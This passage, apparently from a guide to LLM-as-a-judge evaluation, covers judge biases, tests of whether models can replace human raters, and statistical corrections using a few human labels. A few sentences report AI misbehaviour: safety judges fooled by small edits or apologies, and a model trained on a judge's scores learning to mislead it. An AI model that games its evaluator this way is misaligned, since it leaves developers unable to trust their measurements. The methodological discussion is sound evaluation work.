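What differed was how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. Cao and colleagues estimated these weights with a formula:

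P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)))

Here d is 1 if answer A has more of an attribute and −1 if answer B does, w is the weight of that attribute, and b is a constant. Of the lighthouse keepers' two replies about fog, reply A is more detailed but mentions a wireless set in 1890, and reply B fits the period. Suppose b is 0 and a judge weights detail at 1.5 and period knowledge at 0.5. The sum is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the judge prefers A with a probability of 73%. A judge with the weights reversed prefers B with the same probability, even though both judges detected the wireless.

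The weights were stable for each judge but differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. For example, Gemma 4 31B weighted following instructions more heavily than correctness, and the older Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy more heavily than correctness.

The 85.9% agreement rate overstates how alike the judges are. It counts only attributes on which each judge gave the same verdict in both orders, which leaves out many doubtful cases, and it excludes two judges with severe position bias. Agreement was also lower on some important attributes, including factual accuracy. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64% of the time. Because factual accuracy is not a matter of taste, at least some of these disagreements must be errors.

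A developer can use this to sort disagreements. If a judge fails to detect that wireless is too modern for 1890, that is an error, and a better judge or a note in the prompt may help. If it detects the anachronism but scores the livelier reply higher, it is applying a different standard. That is legitimate if the developer only asked which reply was better, but if the developer asked which reply fits the role, the judge has made a different kind of error by not following its instructions.

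Cao and colleagues also adjusted the weights to match the labels in each collection of pairs, without retraining the judges. Agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0% on average, and all 21 judges improved. The right weights depended on the collection. For example, the preferred answers tended to be longer in one and shorter in another, so a fixed correction for length would have helped with one and hurt with the other. The method can't correct a judge's mistakes about the attributes themselves, and it needs some labels that represent the developer's standard. A later section explains how to use a small number of human labels.

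### Terse and unpleasant characters

Biases about length and tone probably do the most damage when judging role fidelity, because a role can require the very length or tone that a judge scores low. This is an inference from tests on other tasks. Position bias is unrelated to the character, and judging the answers in both orders removes most of it. A judge that favors length will rank Thomas Pender's clipped answer about the bell below a flowing one in either order. Newer judges that penalize padding should score Pender more fairly, but they may mark down a pompous lawyer whose role calls for repetition.

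The evidence on tone is the most worrying. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges on correct answers to factual questions. GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten these answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone for an earlier benchmark. The tone affected judges from 2026 at least as strongly as those from 2024. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text and cost far less than ordinary judges. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

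An angry tone is out of place in an answer to a science question, so judges may have had some reason to mark it down. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear. Some rewritten answers changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which suggests that the wording mattered as well as the emotion. A judge that has read a role card for a bitter old man may accept his bitterness.

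Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour answers like its own, could add to the problem. Most assistants are polite by default, so a judge with this bias would favour a polite Pender. If the model playing Pender was also trained on that judge's feedback, both may apply the same mild standard of "gruff", and the judge would then give full marks to a character that people find far too nice.

A developer can test whether a judge favors friendly replies over ones that fit the role. For each unpleasant or terse role, the developer writes one reply that fits the role card and a friendlier, fuller one that doesn't. The judge compares the two with and without the card, in both orders each time. If it prefers the friendly reply without the card but switches to the fitting one when given the card, it is applying the role. If it prefers the friendly reply both times, its scores for that role measure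 politeness.

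## Testing whether a model can stand in for human raters

Human raters disagree with each other, so developers can't require a model judge to match them perfectly. Comparing the judge with the raters' majority vote has the same problem, because individual raters also disagree with the majority. There is also no standard score for deciding that a judge is good enough. Developers can more usefully test whether the judge agrees with the group as closely as one of its own members does.

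### Leaving out one rater at a time

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turned this comparison into a statistical test. The test needs at least three people to each label the same items, usually 50 to 100.

1. The developer leaves out one person and scores that person's label on each item by the share of the remaining people who gave the same label. For numerical ratings, the score depends on the distance from the others' ratings.
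2. The model's label gets a score in the same way, against the same remaining people.
3. The developer counts the share of items on which the model scored at least as high as the person, and the share on which the person scored at least as high as the model. Ties count for both.
4. A significance test checks whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus a margin, ε (epsilon), which allows for the model's lower cost.
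5. The developer repeats this for every person and corrects for running several tests at once.
6. If the model beats at least half of the people, it passes.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol mark 100 replies by Thomas Pender, the lighthouse keeper of 1890, as in character or not. Ann, Ben and the model mark one reply as in character, and Carol marks it as out of character. If Carol is left out, the model matches both remaining people and Carol matches neither, so the model wins. If Ann is left out, she and the model both match Ben but not Carol, so they tie.

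Suppose that over all 100 replies the model does better than Carol on 8, worse on 12, and ties on 80. Its share is 88% and hers is 92%. With ε at 0.15, the model's share only has to be significantly above 77%, and it is (p is about 0.008). The model has "beaten" Carol, although she fitted the group slightly better, because the test only requires it to be not much worse than she is.

Whether a model passes depends heavily on the margin, ε, so a pass means little to a reader who doesn't know it. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. Experts get the largest margin because their labels cost the most, but this also gives the model the most leeway on tasks that need expertise. When they varied ε for four models, all four passed on most datasets with ε above 0.3 and failed on nearly every dataset with ε below 0.05.

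### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. Two of the models couldn't process images, so only four took the tests that needed them. These are the results with a plain prompt:

| Task | Raters | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| Opinions on aspects of a restaurant | Crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
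| How articles present climate change | Skilled | 5 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions in images | Skilled | 2 of 4 |
| Relations between pairs of words | Crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | Experts | 2 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | Skilled | 2 of 6 |
| Descriptions of tangram pictures | Crowd workers | 1 of 4 |
| Quality of summaries | Experts | 0 of 6 |
| Comparison of two models' conversations | Experts | 0 of 6 |

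The models passed 25 of the 56 tests. Two models also passed on summaries when the prompt included four solved examples, but no model passed the last task with any prompt. That task is the closest to what a preference judge does. GPT-4o beat none of the three experts on it, although it scored well by the usual measure. It matched the experts' majority 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 66% of the time.

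Failing the test doesn't prove that a model is worse than people, since there may be too little data to show that it is nearly as good. In this dataset, most conversations had labels from only two experts, so leaving one out usually left just one label to compare with.

A model can also pass without judging well if most items get the same score. Experts gave the summaries the top score for consistency with the source text 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small open model, also gave mostly top scores and passed on this aspect, although its scores for summaries overall correlated at only 0.12 with the experts'. In role-play, if nearly all of Pender's replies are in character, a judge that rates every reply as in character will match the human raters well. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels. A developer could also add more replies with known mistakes to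 the sample.

### A test with three people and 50 items

Other researchers have begun to use the test to justify their judges. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to read a sentence and choose which of five descriptions explained why an inner part of a language model had responded to it. Three graduate students did the same for 50 items, and the researchers set ε at 0.15. The average share from step 3 was 0.89 for Gemini and 0.81 for the students. Gemini beat two of the three students and passed the test.

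Because ties count for both sides, these shares mean that Gemini did better than the left-out student on about 19% of items (nine or ten of the 50) and worse on about 11% (five or six). For a student with these average figures, the margin of error on Gemini's 8-point lead would be about 15 points, so the lead could easily be chance. The result is significant only after ε adds another 15 points to the lead. The test therefore supports the claim that Gemini is not much worse than a graduate student at this task, but not the claim that it is better.

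With only three students in the comparison, losing to one more would have turned the model's pass into a failure. The number of students beaten is also a poor measure of the size of a lead. On a second task, choosing the better of two descriptions, another Gemini model beat all three students but led by only 0.897 to 0.885.

The significance test is also limited because it treats the 50 items as a sample of many similar ones but treats the three student raters as fixed. More items would make the comparison with these students more precise, but would not show how the model compares with other people. Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that their judges can reliably replace human raters in these tasks, but three students and 50 items are too few to establish this.

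Tests of this size aren't unusual. *Don't \`Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) also relied on three graduate students, with 74 items of one kind and 72 of another. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 raters, but each compared only ten pairs, too few to test the model against any individual rater. The researchers therefore reported only the average share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person.

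### When each person rates only a few items

Large preference datasets often come from many people who each label a small part. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) adapts the test to such data. The paper's authors include all three people who devised the original test.

The new test draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, without tracking which person gave which label. The software then replaces one of the three labels with the model's and measures agreement before and after, using Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, but it also works with more than two raters and with missing labels. The software repeats this hundreds of times, and the model passes if disagreement grows by less than a tenth in at least 95% of the samples. For example, if human agreement is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60, so agreement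 must stay above 0.34.

In simulations with known correct labels, using 100 items, this test accepted 88% of the models that were more accurate than the human raters. With 200 items, it accepted 98%. It accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate models. On a set of photographs with known correct labels, it accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations. Role-play has no known correct labels, so nobody can check the test on it this way.

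Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every format, which left 201 combinations of model and dataset. When the models reasoned step by step, 71 combinations passed, or 35%. When each model used whichever of up to five kinds of prompt suited it best, 95 passed, or 47%. Some of this increase may be luck, because a model that gets several attempts is more likely to pass at least once.

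Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its best prompts, passed on 16 of 20 datasets. GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17, no more than Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller open model from 2025. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness. People agreed closely on the loneliness labels (0.90), but replacing one person's label with a model's lowered agreement to 0.61 or less.

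### Four premises behind model judges

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a position paper from August 2025, calls the rush to use model judges premature. It examines four assumptions that researchers commonly make.

Researchers usually support the premise that a model can act as a proxy for human judgment by showing that its scores correlate with people's. The paper argues that the human scores may not be valid either. Its main example is SummEval, a collection of rated summaries that many studies have used to test judges. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5, using a written definition. One later study gave its judge a different definition and a scale from 1 to 3. Another gave no definition and asked its judge either to pick the more fluent of two summaries or to score fluency from 1 to 10. It's unclear what a correlation between such different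 measurements shows.

A developer can avoid that problem by giving people and the judge the same instructions and scale. A mistake that they share is harder to deal with. Suppose Pender mentions his wireless set and none of the three raters knows that wireless came later. A judge that catches the anachronism will score lower than one that misses it, because it disagrees with the raters. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's label, whether or not the majority is right. They also offer a variant for developers who have one trusted expert. A historian could label the replies, and the developer could then check whether the judge or ordinary raters come closer to those labels.

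The next premise is that models are capable evaluators. The paper cites evidence that small changes to a text can make safety judges accept up to 100% of harmful answers, and that adding an apology may be enough. It also warns that a judge's explanation may sound plausible without being the real reason for its verdict. Much of this evidence comes from older models, and some weaknesses, such as position bias, have since shrunk. But neither test for replacing raters would reveal a judge that is easy to fool, because both use ordinary answers. A developer who trains a model on a judge's scores has to test for this separately, because the model may learn to mislead the judge, as the player did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

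The paper also questions whether AI judging can be scaled up safely. One reason is preference leakage between related models. The judges' training data may also have included human labels from well-known test sets, a risk Calderon and colleagues acknowledge for two of their ten datasets. The obvious remedy is to use new items, which is practical when a test needs only about 100. Scaling up doesn't always do harm, though. Lee and colleagues found that AI labels worked about as well as human ones for training models to write summaries and helpful replies.

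The paper accepts that model judges are generally cheaper than human raters but argues that researchers ignore the harm to others. It compares model judges with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Researchers praised the site as cheap and easy to scale, and only later worried about very low wages and falling data quality. Model judges use energy, may carry social biases into their scores, and could take work from people who depend on it. These are reasons to consider the consequences of replacing raters, but they don't show that the judges are inaccurate. Some human rating exposes people to traumatic material, and the paper grants that models could take over part of that work.

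These arguments are reasons to test judges more carefully rather than give them up, and the paper says that judges could be valuable if researchers use them properly. Three of its four authors helped turn its criticisms into a reporting standard, *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), which proposes five forms with 45 questions for anyone who uses a model as a judge. The forms cover the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge. *LLJ Cards* argues that hiring human raters forces researchers to think about what they are measuring, while a judge is so easy to set up that they can skip this step.

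For a test of Pender, the developer would have to state whether the scores measure fidelity to the role or enjoyment, who chose the criteria, and what the criteria miss. The forms also require the judge's exact version, the date of use, and every model and prompt tried before the final choice. This last requirement matters because a developer who tries 20 prompts and reports only the one that passed may just have been lucky. Completed forms help readers spot this kind of problem, but they don't show that a judge is accurate.

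### Why a pass doesn't carry over

Both tests compare one model with one group of people on one sample of items, and changing any of the three can change the result. In the 2025 results, GPT-4o beat all four raters of climate articles but none of the three experts who compared conversations.

Results also differ within a single dataset. For skin lesions, every model passed the test on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. For emotional support, all six models passed on sensitivity but failed on the same four of the other nine criteria, which often required more understanding of emotions or context. A model judging role-play might likewise match human raters on whether a character is entertaining but not on whether a character living in 1890 knows things he shouldn't, and an overall pass would hide that difference.

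Results can differ between groups of raters in the same way. Omar and colleagues tested models on conversations that people had rated for safety, with the raters sorted into 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the test used all the raters, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed in every group. The other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, failed with Latinx raters. These three failures aren't independent, since the models were compared with the same human labels, but a developer who looked only at the overall result would have missed them.

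Language matters too. In PingPong, for example, the same judges' scores for fluency followed people's much more closely in Russian than in English.

Calderon and colleagues advise testing the judge separately in each domain and reporting how many it passes, such as three of five. With three raters in each of five domains, the developer has to correct for 15 comparisons. They say that testing across hundreds of domains remains an open problem, because few developers can afford three raters for each. Role-play soon reaches hundreds of domains if every character or type of role counts as one. Testing a varied selection of roles is a practical compromise, but the judge may still fail on a role outside the selection.

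### How much people agree about preferences

A model can also pass because the human standard is weak. The table shows how much people agreed with each other on four of the preference datasets that Omar and colleagues used. The last column converts this measure to a rate of agreement, assuming that raters choose between two answers and that each is equally likely to win.

| What people compared | Krippendorff's alpha | Approximate agreement |
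|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 0.28 | 64% |
| Generated images | 0.12 | 56% |
| Generated videos | 0.04 | 52% |
| Generated speech | 0.01 | About 50% |

For speech, the human raters agreed no more often than they would by chance, so replacing one of them with a model changes agreement little. In simulations, even a model that answered at random could pass the test once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

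Agreement on text is higher but varies. The experts who compared conversations in the 2025 study had a kappa of 0.49, close to the figure for InstructGPT's labelers. In role-play, RoleRMBench's annotators agreed on nearly all pairs, but the researchers had kept only pairs with a clear winner. PingPong's raters, who scored unfiltered conversations, agreed much less.

Low agreement may mean that raters are careless or that their tastes differ. Giving each rater some of the same pairs again a week later would help to distinguish the two, because careless raters will often contradict their earlier choices, while raters with different tastes will repeat them. Only carelessness is a reason to find better raters. If tastes differ, a judge that always gives the majority's answer will hide the minority's view. For such cases, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of their test, in which a model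 also fails if it makes the labels agree more than people do.

A developer could choose weak raters to help a model pass. Calderon and colleagues say their test can't fully prevent this. They ask researchers to describe their raters, publish the labels, report how well the raters agreed, and use a smaller ε when agreement is low.

### What happens when contractors do the rating

The raters in published tests are often students or the researchers themselves, but AI companies mostly buy labels from contractors. Two articles in the news outlet 404 Media describe how some of these contractors work. One of them, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), reported on September 14 that OpenAI had hundreds of contractors reading real conversations with ChatGPT. The contractors summarise what the user wants, then rate and criticise several possible answers. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human reviewers.

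Eight days later, in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox described projects for OpenAI that can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document. The rules forbid them to use AI in their work. Two of the three contractors Cox interviewed about these projects said people had lost their jobs for using it, and one contractor shared an apparent termination letter. Mercor, which hires such contractors, said it immediately removes anyone it catches. Catching them is difficult, and reviewers are told not to use AI detectors, which the document calls unreliable, but to look for signs such as repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work.

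A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. These accounts come from a few anonymous people, so they show that such things happen but not how often.

The three kinds of misconduct affect the data differently. Suppose careful raters choose the better answer 80% of the time. If a tenth of the raters choose at random, the overall rate falls to 77%. If that tenth instead tries to pick the worse answer, and can tell the two apart as well as careful raters can, the rate falls to 74%. In both cases most labels are still right, and collecting more of them can make up for the errors.

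Raters who copy a model's verdicts do a different kind of harm, because their labels carry the model's biases into the supposed human standard. Copying can also make the test for replacing raters worthless. Suppose Carol secretly copies her answers from the model that the developer is testing. When Ann is left out, she and the model are each compared with Ben and Carol. If Ann agrees with the model, they tie. If Ann disagrees with the model and Ben agrees with it, the model wins. If Ben agrees with Ann instead, she matches Ben and the model matches Carol, so they tie again. The model can never lose to Ann or, for the same reason, to Ben, so it will pass even if its verdicts are random.

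Developers can include some pairs with an obvious winner to catch raters who choose at random or sabotage the work. This won't catch someone who copies from a capable model, because the model will usually get the obvious pairs right.

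## Combining a few human labels with many model labels

An AI judge that passes a test for replacing human raters still makes mistakes, and collecting more of its verdicts won't remove a consistent bias. Developers can instead have people label a few hundred answers, measure the judge's mistakes on those, and use the results to correct its verdicts on the rest.

### Correcting the pass rate

Suppose a judge reads 10,000 replies by Thomas Pender, the lighthouse keeper of 1890, and passes 80% of them as in character. People have checked a sample of its verdicts. They found that it passes 90% of the good replies (its true positive rate) and 30% of the bad ones (its false positive rate). The replies that pass come from both groups:

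observed rate = true rate × true positive rate + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For Pender, this is (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), so about 83% of his replies are in character. This matches the judge's 8,000 passes, which consist of 7,500 of the 8,333 good replies and 500 of the 1,667 bad ones.

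Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and it is a standard correction for imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, because the uncorrected rate is too high for weak players and too low for strong ones. With Pender's judge, wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out when 75% of replies are good. A player with 50% good replies would get a pass rate of 60%, and one with 95% would get 87%, so a real gap of 45 points would be measured as 27.

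### How the correction adds uncertainty

The developer knows the judge's error rates only from a sample, so the corrected figure is less certain than the number of verdicts suggests. Its variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × F(1 − F)/m₀ + θ² × T(1 − T)/m₁] / (T − F)²

Here p is the observed rate, θ the true rate, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate. The judge gave n verdicts, and people labelled m₁ good replies and m₀ bad ones. Collecting more verdicts shrinks only the first term. When the judge is poor, T − F is small, and dividing by it magnifies every error. With T − F at 0.6, the margin of error is 1.7 times what the bracketed terms alone would give, and at 0.2 it is five times what they would give.

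If people label 200 randomly chosen replies from Pender, they will find about 167 good ones and 33 bad ones. The corrected estimate is then 83%, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The developer could get a margin of only about 5 points by ignoring the judge and counting the good replies among those 200. The corrected estimate is less precise because it uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors, not to estimate Pender's share of good replies directly.

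The correction is more useful if the developer can measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for many players. Chungpa Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays accurate even if a new player has a different share of good replies, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same.

### When the judge errs differently on different players

The judge's error rates often differ from one player to another. Suppose a second model also plays Pender, and its bad replies are so well written that the judge passes 60% of them instead of 30%. The developer doesn't know this and corrects both players' scores with the same error rates.

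| | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are really good | 70% | 65% |
| Replies the judge passes | 72% | 79.5% |
| Corrected with the first player's error rates | 70% | 82.5% |

The second player is 5 points worse, but the judge scores it 7.5 points higher, and the correction widens that lead to 12.5 points. Any of the biases described earlier, such as a preference for a related model's style, could cause such a difference in error rates.

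Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. These are the differences between each judge's true and false positive rates, where 1 is a perfect judge and 0 a useless one:

| Subject | Judge | On Gemma 3's answers | On Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
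| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Using the same error rates for both players produced a confident estimate that ranked them in the wrong order.

Fiedler advises developers to measure the judge separately on each player and to report the difference with its margin of error. If the margin excludes zero, the players shouldn't share a correction. Even if it includes zero, a small difference may remain, which matters when two players are nearly tied. These checks need human labels for every player, so they offset part of the labeling that a shared correction saves.

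### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts with fresh labels for each player. People label a random sample of the player's replies, and the developer compares their pass rate with the judge's on the same sample:

estimate = judge's rate on all other replies + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge passes 80% of Pender's other replies. On the 200 replies that people also labelled, it passes 79% and people pass 82.5%. The judge is 3.5 points too strict on the sample, so we add 3.5 points to the 80% and estimate that people would pass 83.5% of the other replies. This correction doesn't depend on why the judge is too strict or whether it treats other players differently.

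A poor judge's verdicts can add more noise than information. The usual remedy is to take a weighted average of this estimate and the rate from the human labels alone, with a weight that depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's. For Pender, the best weight on the first estimate is about 0.52, which gives 83.0% with a margin of error of about 4.3 points, compared with 5.2 for the human labels alone.

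Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, express the benefit as the number of human labels that each label is now worth. With an unlimited supply of verdicts, it is at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. For Pender's judge, ρ² is about 0.31, so each label is worth 1.45 labels, and 200 labels do the work of about 290. They also prove that no other unbiased method can do better with a random sample of pass-or-fail labels, if it treats the judge as a black box.

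### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

A method can sometimes do better by accepting a small bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood to estimate the player's true rate and the judge's two error rates together, by finding the three values that make all the observed labels most probable.

Each reply contributes one probability to this calculation. If people and the judge both pass a reply, its probability is θ × T. If people pass it and the judge rejects it, the probability is θ × (1 − T). For replies that people reject, 1 − θ replaces θ and F replaces T. For a reply that only the judge has read, the probability of a pass is the observed rate in the first formula above. The software multiplies these probabilities and searches for the values of θ, T and F that give the largest product.

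With few human labels, the search can settle on implausible error rates. Shen and colleagues therefore restrict each rate to a range calculated from the human labels. If the judge passed 6 of 20 bad replies, its estimated false positive rate must lie between about 21% and 43%. If it passed 60 of 200, the range narrows to about 27% to 34%. These are 75% ranges, so the true error rate will sometimes lie outside them, which biases the result. They accept this bias because the restriction makes the estimates vary less from sample to sample.

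The method was tested on toxic comments and on unsafe answers from a chatbot. Its average squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of the best simpler method, including an improved form of prediction-powered inference, which is roughly the gain from 10% more human labels. A second version groups the items by the judge's confidence and estimates the error rates in each group. It reduced the squared error by up to about 30%, equivalent to some 40% more labels.

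The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. With many human labels, the method without limits should eventually be more accurate, because its random error keeps shrinking while the bias from a wrong limit remains. The method with limits also uses the same labels to set the limits and to make the estimate, which the researchers' mathematical analysis doesn't cover.

### Why the newest models are the hardest case

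Developers most need cheap labels for new models, which may be better than any available judge. When they are, the judge's uncorrected verdicts can be badly misleading. Suppose a judge can answer 80 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and its answers serve as the answer key. Player A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and player B gets the same 80 right plus 10 more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it marks right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right. A therefore scores 95 and B scores 90, even though B answered more questions correctly. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on questions with two possible answers if both players get right every question the judge gets right.

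Correcting the verdicts with human labels solves this problem, but their main theorem limits how many human labels the judge can save. If the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the player's answers are good, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. The developer then needs at least half as many human labels as without a judge, however many verdicts the judge provides.

The reason is that the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are bad answers to find. Suppose 10% of a player's answers are bad, and a judge catches all of them but also rejects an equal number of good ones. It agrees with people 90% of the time, which is the same as the player's score. Half of its rejections are wrong, so the developer can't rely on a rejection to identify a bad answer. Here ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8. At that agreement rate, no judge could do better on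 this player, and one that missed some bad answers would do worse.

In experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, a human label combined with model labels was usually worth well under two human labels alone on general-knowledge questions. It was worth more than two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped, but a label was still worth less than two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. The models are old, but the theorem applies to any player and judge that meet its condition.

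A judge can save more human work if judging is easier than answering. For example, if it makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the player, the limit rises from two to eight. Judging may be easier than answering in role-play when a checklist divides the role into simple requirements. In TRACE Bench, the judge agreed with people on 93% of items, and players met about 85% of the requirements. If the judge wrongly passed as many items as it wrongly failed, each human label would be worth about 2.1 labels used without the judge. But if players improved until they met 95% of requirements and the judge still agreed with people 93% of the time, each label would be worth only about 1.07, and the judge would save almost no human work in estimating the player's score.

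### Sending doubtful verdicts to people

Corrections of this kind improve a player's overall score, but don't show which verdicts are wrong. A developer who needs the right verdict on each item can let people decide the doubtful ones. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, developed a way to find these when a panel of judges chooses between two answers. They look for three warning signs:

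- The panel as a whole has no clear preference.
- A judge's own confidence doesn't match what the other judges' responses predict, or the judge is unsure.
- The preferences change when the researchers swap the answers or reword the criteria.

Their software compares each sign with its usual level on other items and converts it to a percentile. It then combines the percentiles a, b and c into a risk score:

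risk = 1 − ∛[(1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)]

If the percentiles are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the risk is about 0.73. This is higher than their average of 0.67 because one very unusual sign raises the risk more than it would raise an average. Calculating the risk requires no human labels, but it does require access to the probabilities behind the judges' verdicts.

The researchers tested the score on five collections with known labels. In the table, the last column follows from the other two.

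| Collection | Panel's errors overall | Errors in the lower-risk half | Errors in the higher-risk half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (people's preferences) | 34% | 20% | 49% |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 23% | 6% | 40% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 37% | 24% | 50% |
| LLMEval² (mixed) | 21% | 16% | 26% |

On Chatbot Arena, the panel did no better than chance on the higher-risk half, so a developer could ignore its judgments there and lose nothing. Even on the lower-risk half, it disagreed with people on a fifth of the items. Some of those disagreements are probably differences of taste, which no risk score can remove. Role-play comparisons are probably more like Chatbot Arena than MMLU.

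The score was also only modestly better than simpler measures. On MMLU, for example, the error rate in the lower-risk half was 6.2%, compared with 7.9% for the best alternative.

The hardest errors to find are those that all the judges make confidently, because all three warning signs can stay low. Ba and colleagues report that their score is better than other methods at finding risky verdicts on which the panel mostly agrees, but it still relies on some sign of doubt in the judges' behaviour. People should therefore also check a random sample of the verdicts that look safe. This sample also helps because labels on doubtful items alone would make the judge look worse than it is and distort any correction based on them.

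### Choosing which answers people label

Before relying on a judge, a developer may want to know how closely its scores follow people's. A small random sample can give a misleading answer by chance. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use other models to find a more representative sample:

1. The judge and several other models score all the answers.
2. The software calculates how strongly the judge's scores correlate with the other models' scores.
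3. It draws 20 random samples and calculates the same correlation within each.
4. People label the sample whose correlation is closest to the one for all the answers.

Suppose the judge's correlation with the other models is 0.70 overall, and 0.58, 0.69 and 0.81 in three of the samples. Of these three, the software would choose the second, because 0.69 is closest to 0.70. The judge's correlation with people in that sample is then used to estimate its correlation with people across the whole set.

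Across 15 datasets and four measures of agreement, this method reduced the average error of the estimate by 18.7% compared with a random sample. It needed 32.5% fewer human labels to reach the same accuracy. In a medical example, where experts' time is expensive, it saved up to $1,041.67. The method helped less in deciding whether a judge was good enough to use. It beat random selection in about 65% of those comparisons, against 84% when the aim was to estimate the correlation.

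The method works only if a sample that is typical of how the models agree with each other is also typical of how they agree with people. This may not be true in role-play. If all the models score polite characters highly, a sample can match their agreement with each other perfectly and still contain too few of the gruff replies on which people would disagree with them. The chosen sample is also not random, so the usual margins of error don't apply. A developer who needs a trustworthy margin of error should use a random sample instead.

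### People and judges at Netflix

Netflix has tested a system that combines several of these ideas. In its mobile app, a model writes a short explanation of why a member might like a title, usually by comparing it to something the member has watched. During the tests, the system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, too many for people to read. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how judges check them, and Netflix also published an account on its technology blog on October 14, 2026.

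Netflix's writing experts decide what makes an explanation acceptable and write guidelines for both the human raters and the model judges. People first labelled about 900 examples and gave a written reason each time they failed one. Each of the three essential criteria has its own judge. To improve a judge, another model rewrites its instructions using cases where the judge's verdict differed from a person's, and cases where both rejected an explanation but for different reasons.

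When a judge rejects an explanation, the writing model receives the judge's reason and tries again, up to three times. If the explanation still fails, Netflix shows none, because a missing explanation does less harm than a bad one. Over 75% of explanations eventually passed.

Each week, at least three people rescore about 300 explanations, including some that the judges rejected. The sample contains extra explanations for new titles, where problems are likely to appear first. The raters' majority verdict counts as the correct answer. Like the Alternative Annotator Test, the weekly check compares the judge with individual raters instead of a fixed target. The judge's score can be at most two standard deviations below the average rater's.

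This standard becomes lenient when raters disagree. If three raters catch 95%, 85% and 75% of the bad explanations, their average is 85% and the standard deviation is 10 points, so a judge that catches 65% still passes, although it did worse than every rater. No judge fell below the limit during the main five-week test. This is encouraging, but it means the procedure for repairing a drifted judge has never run in live use.

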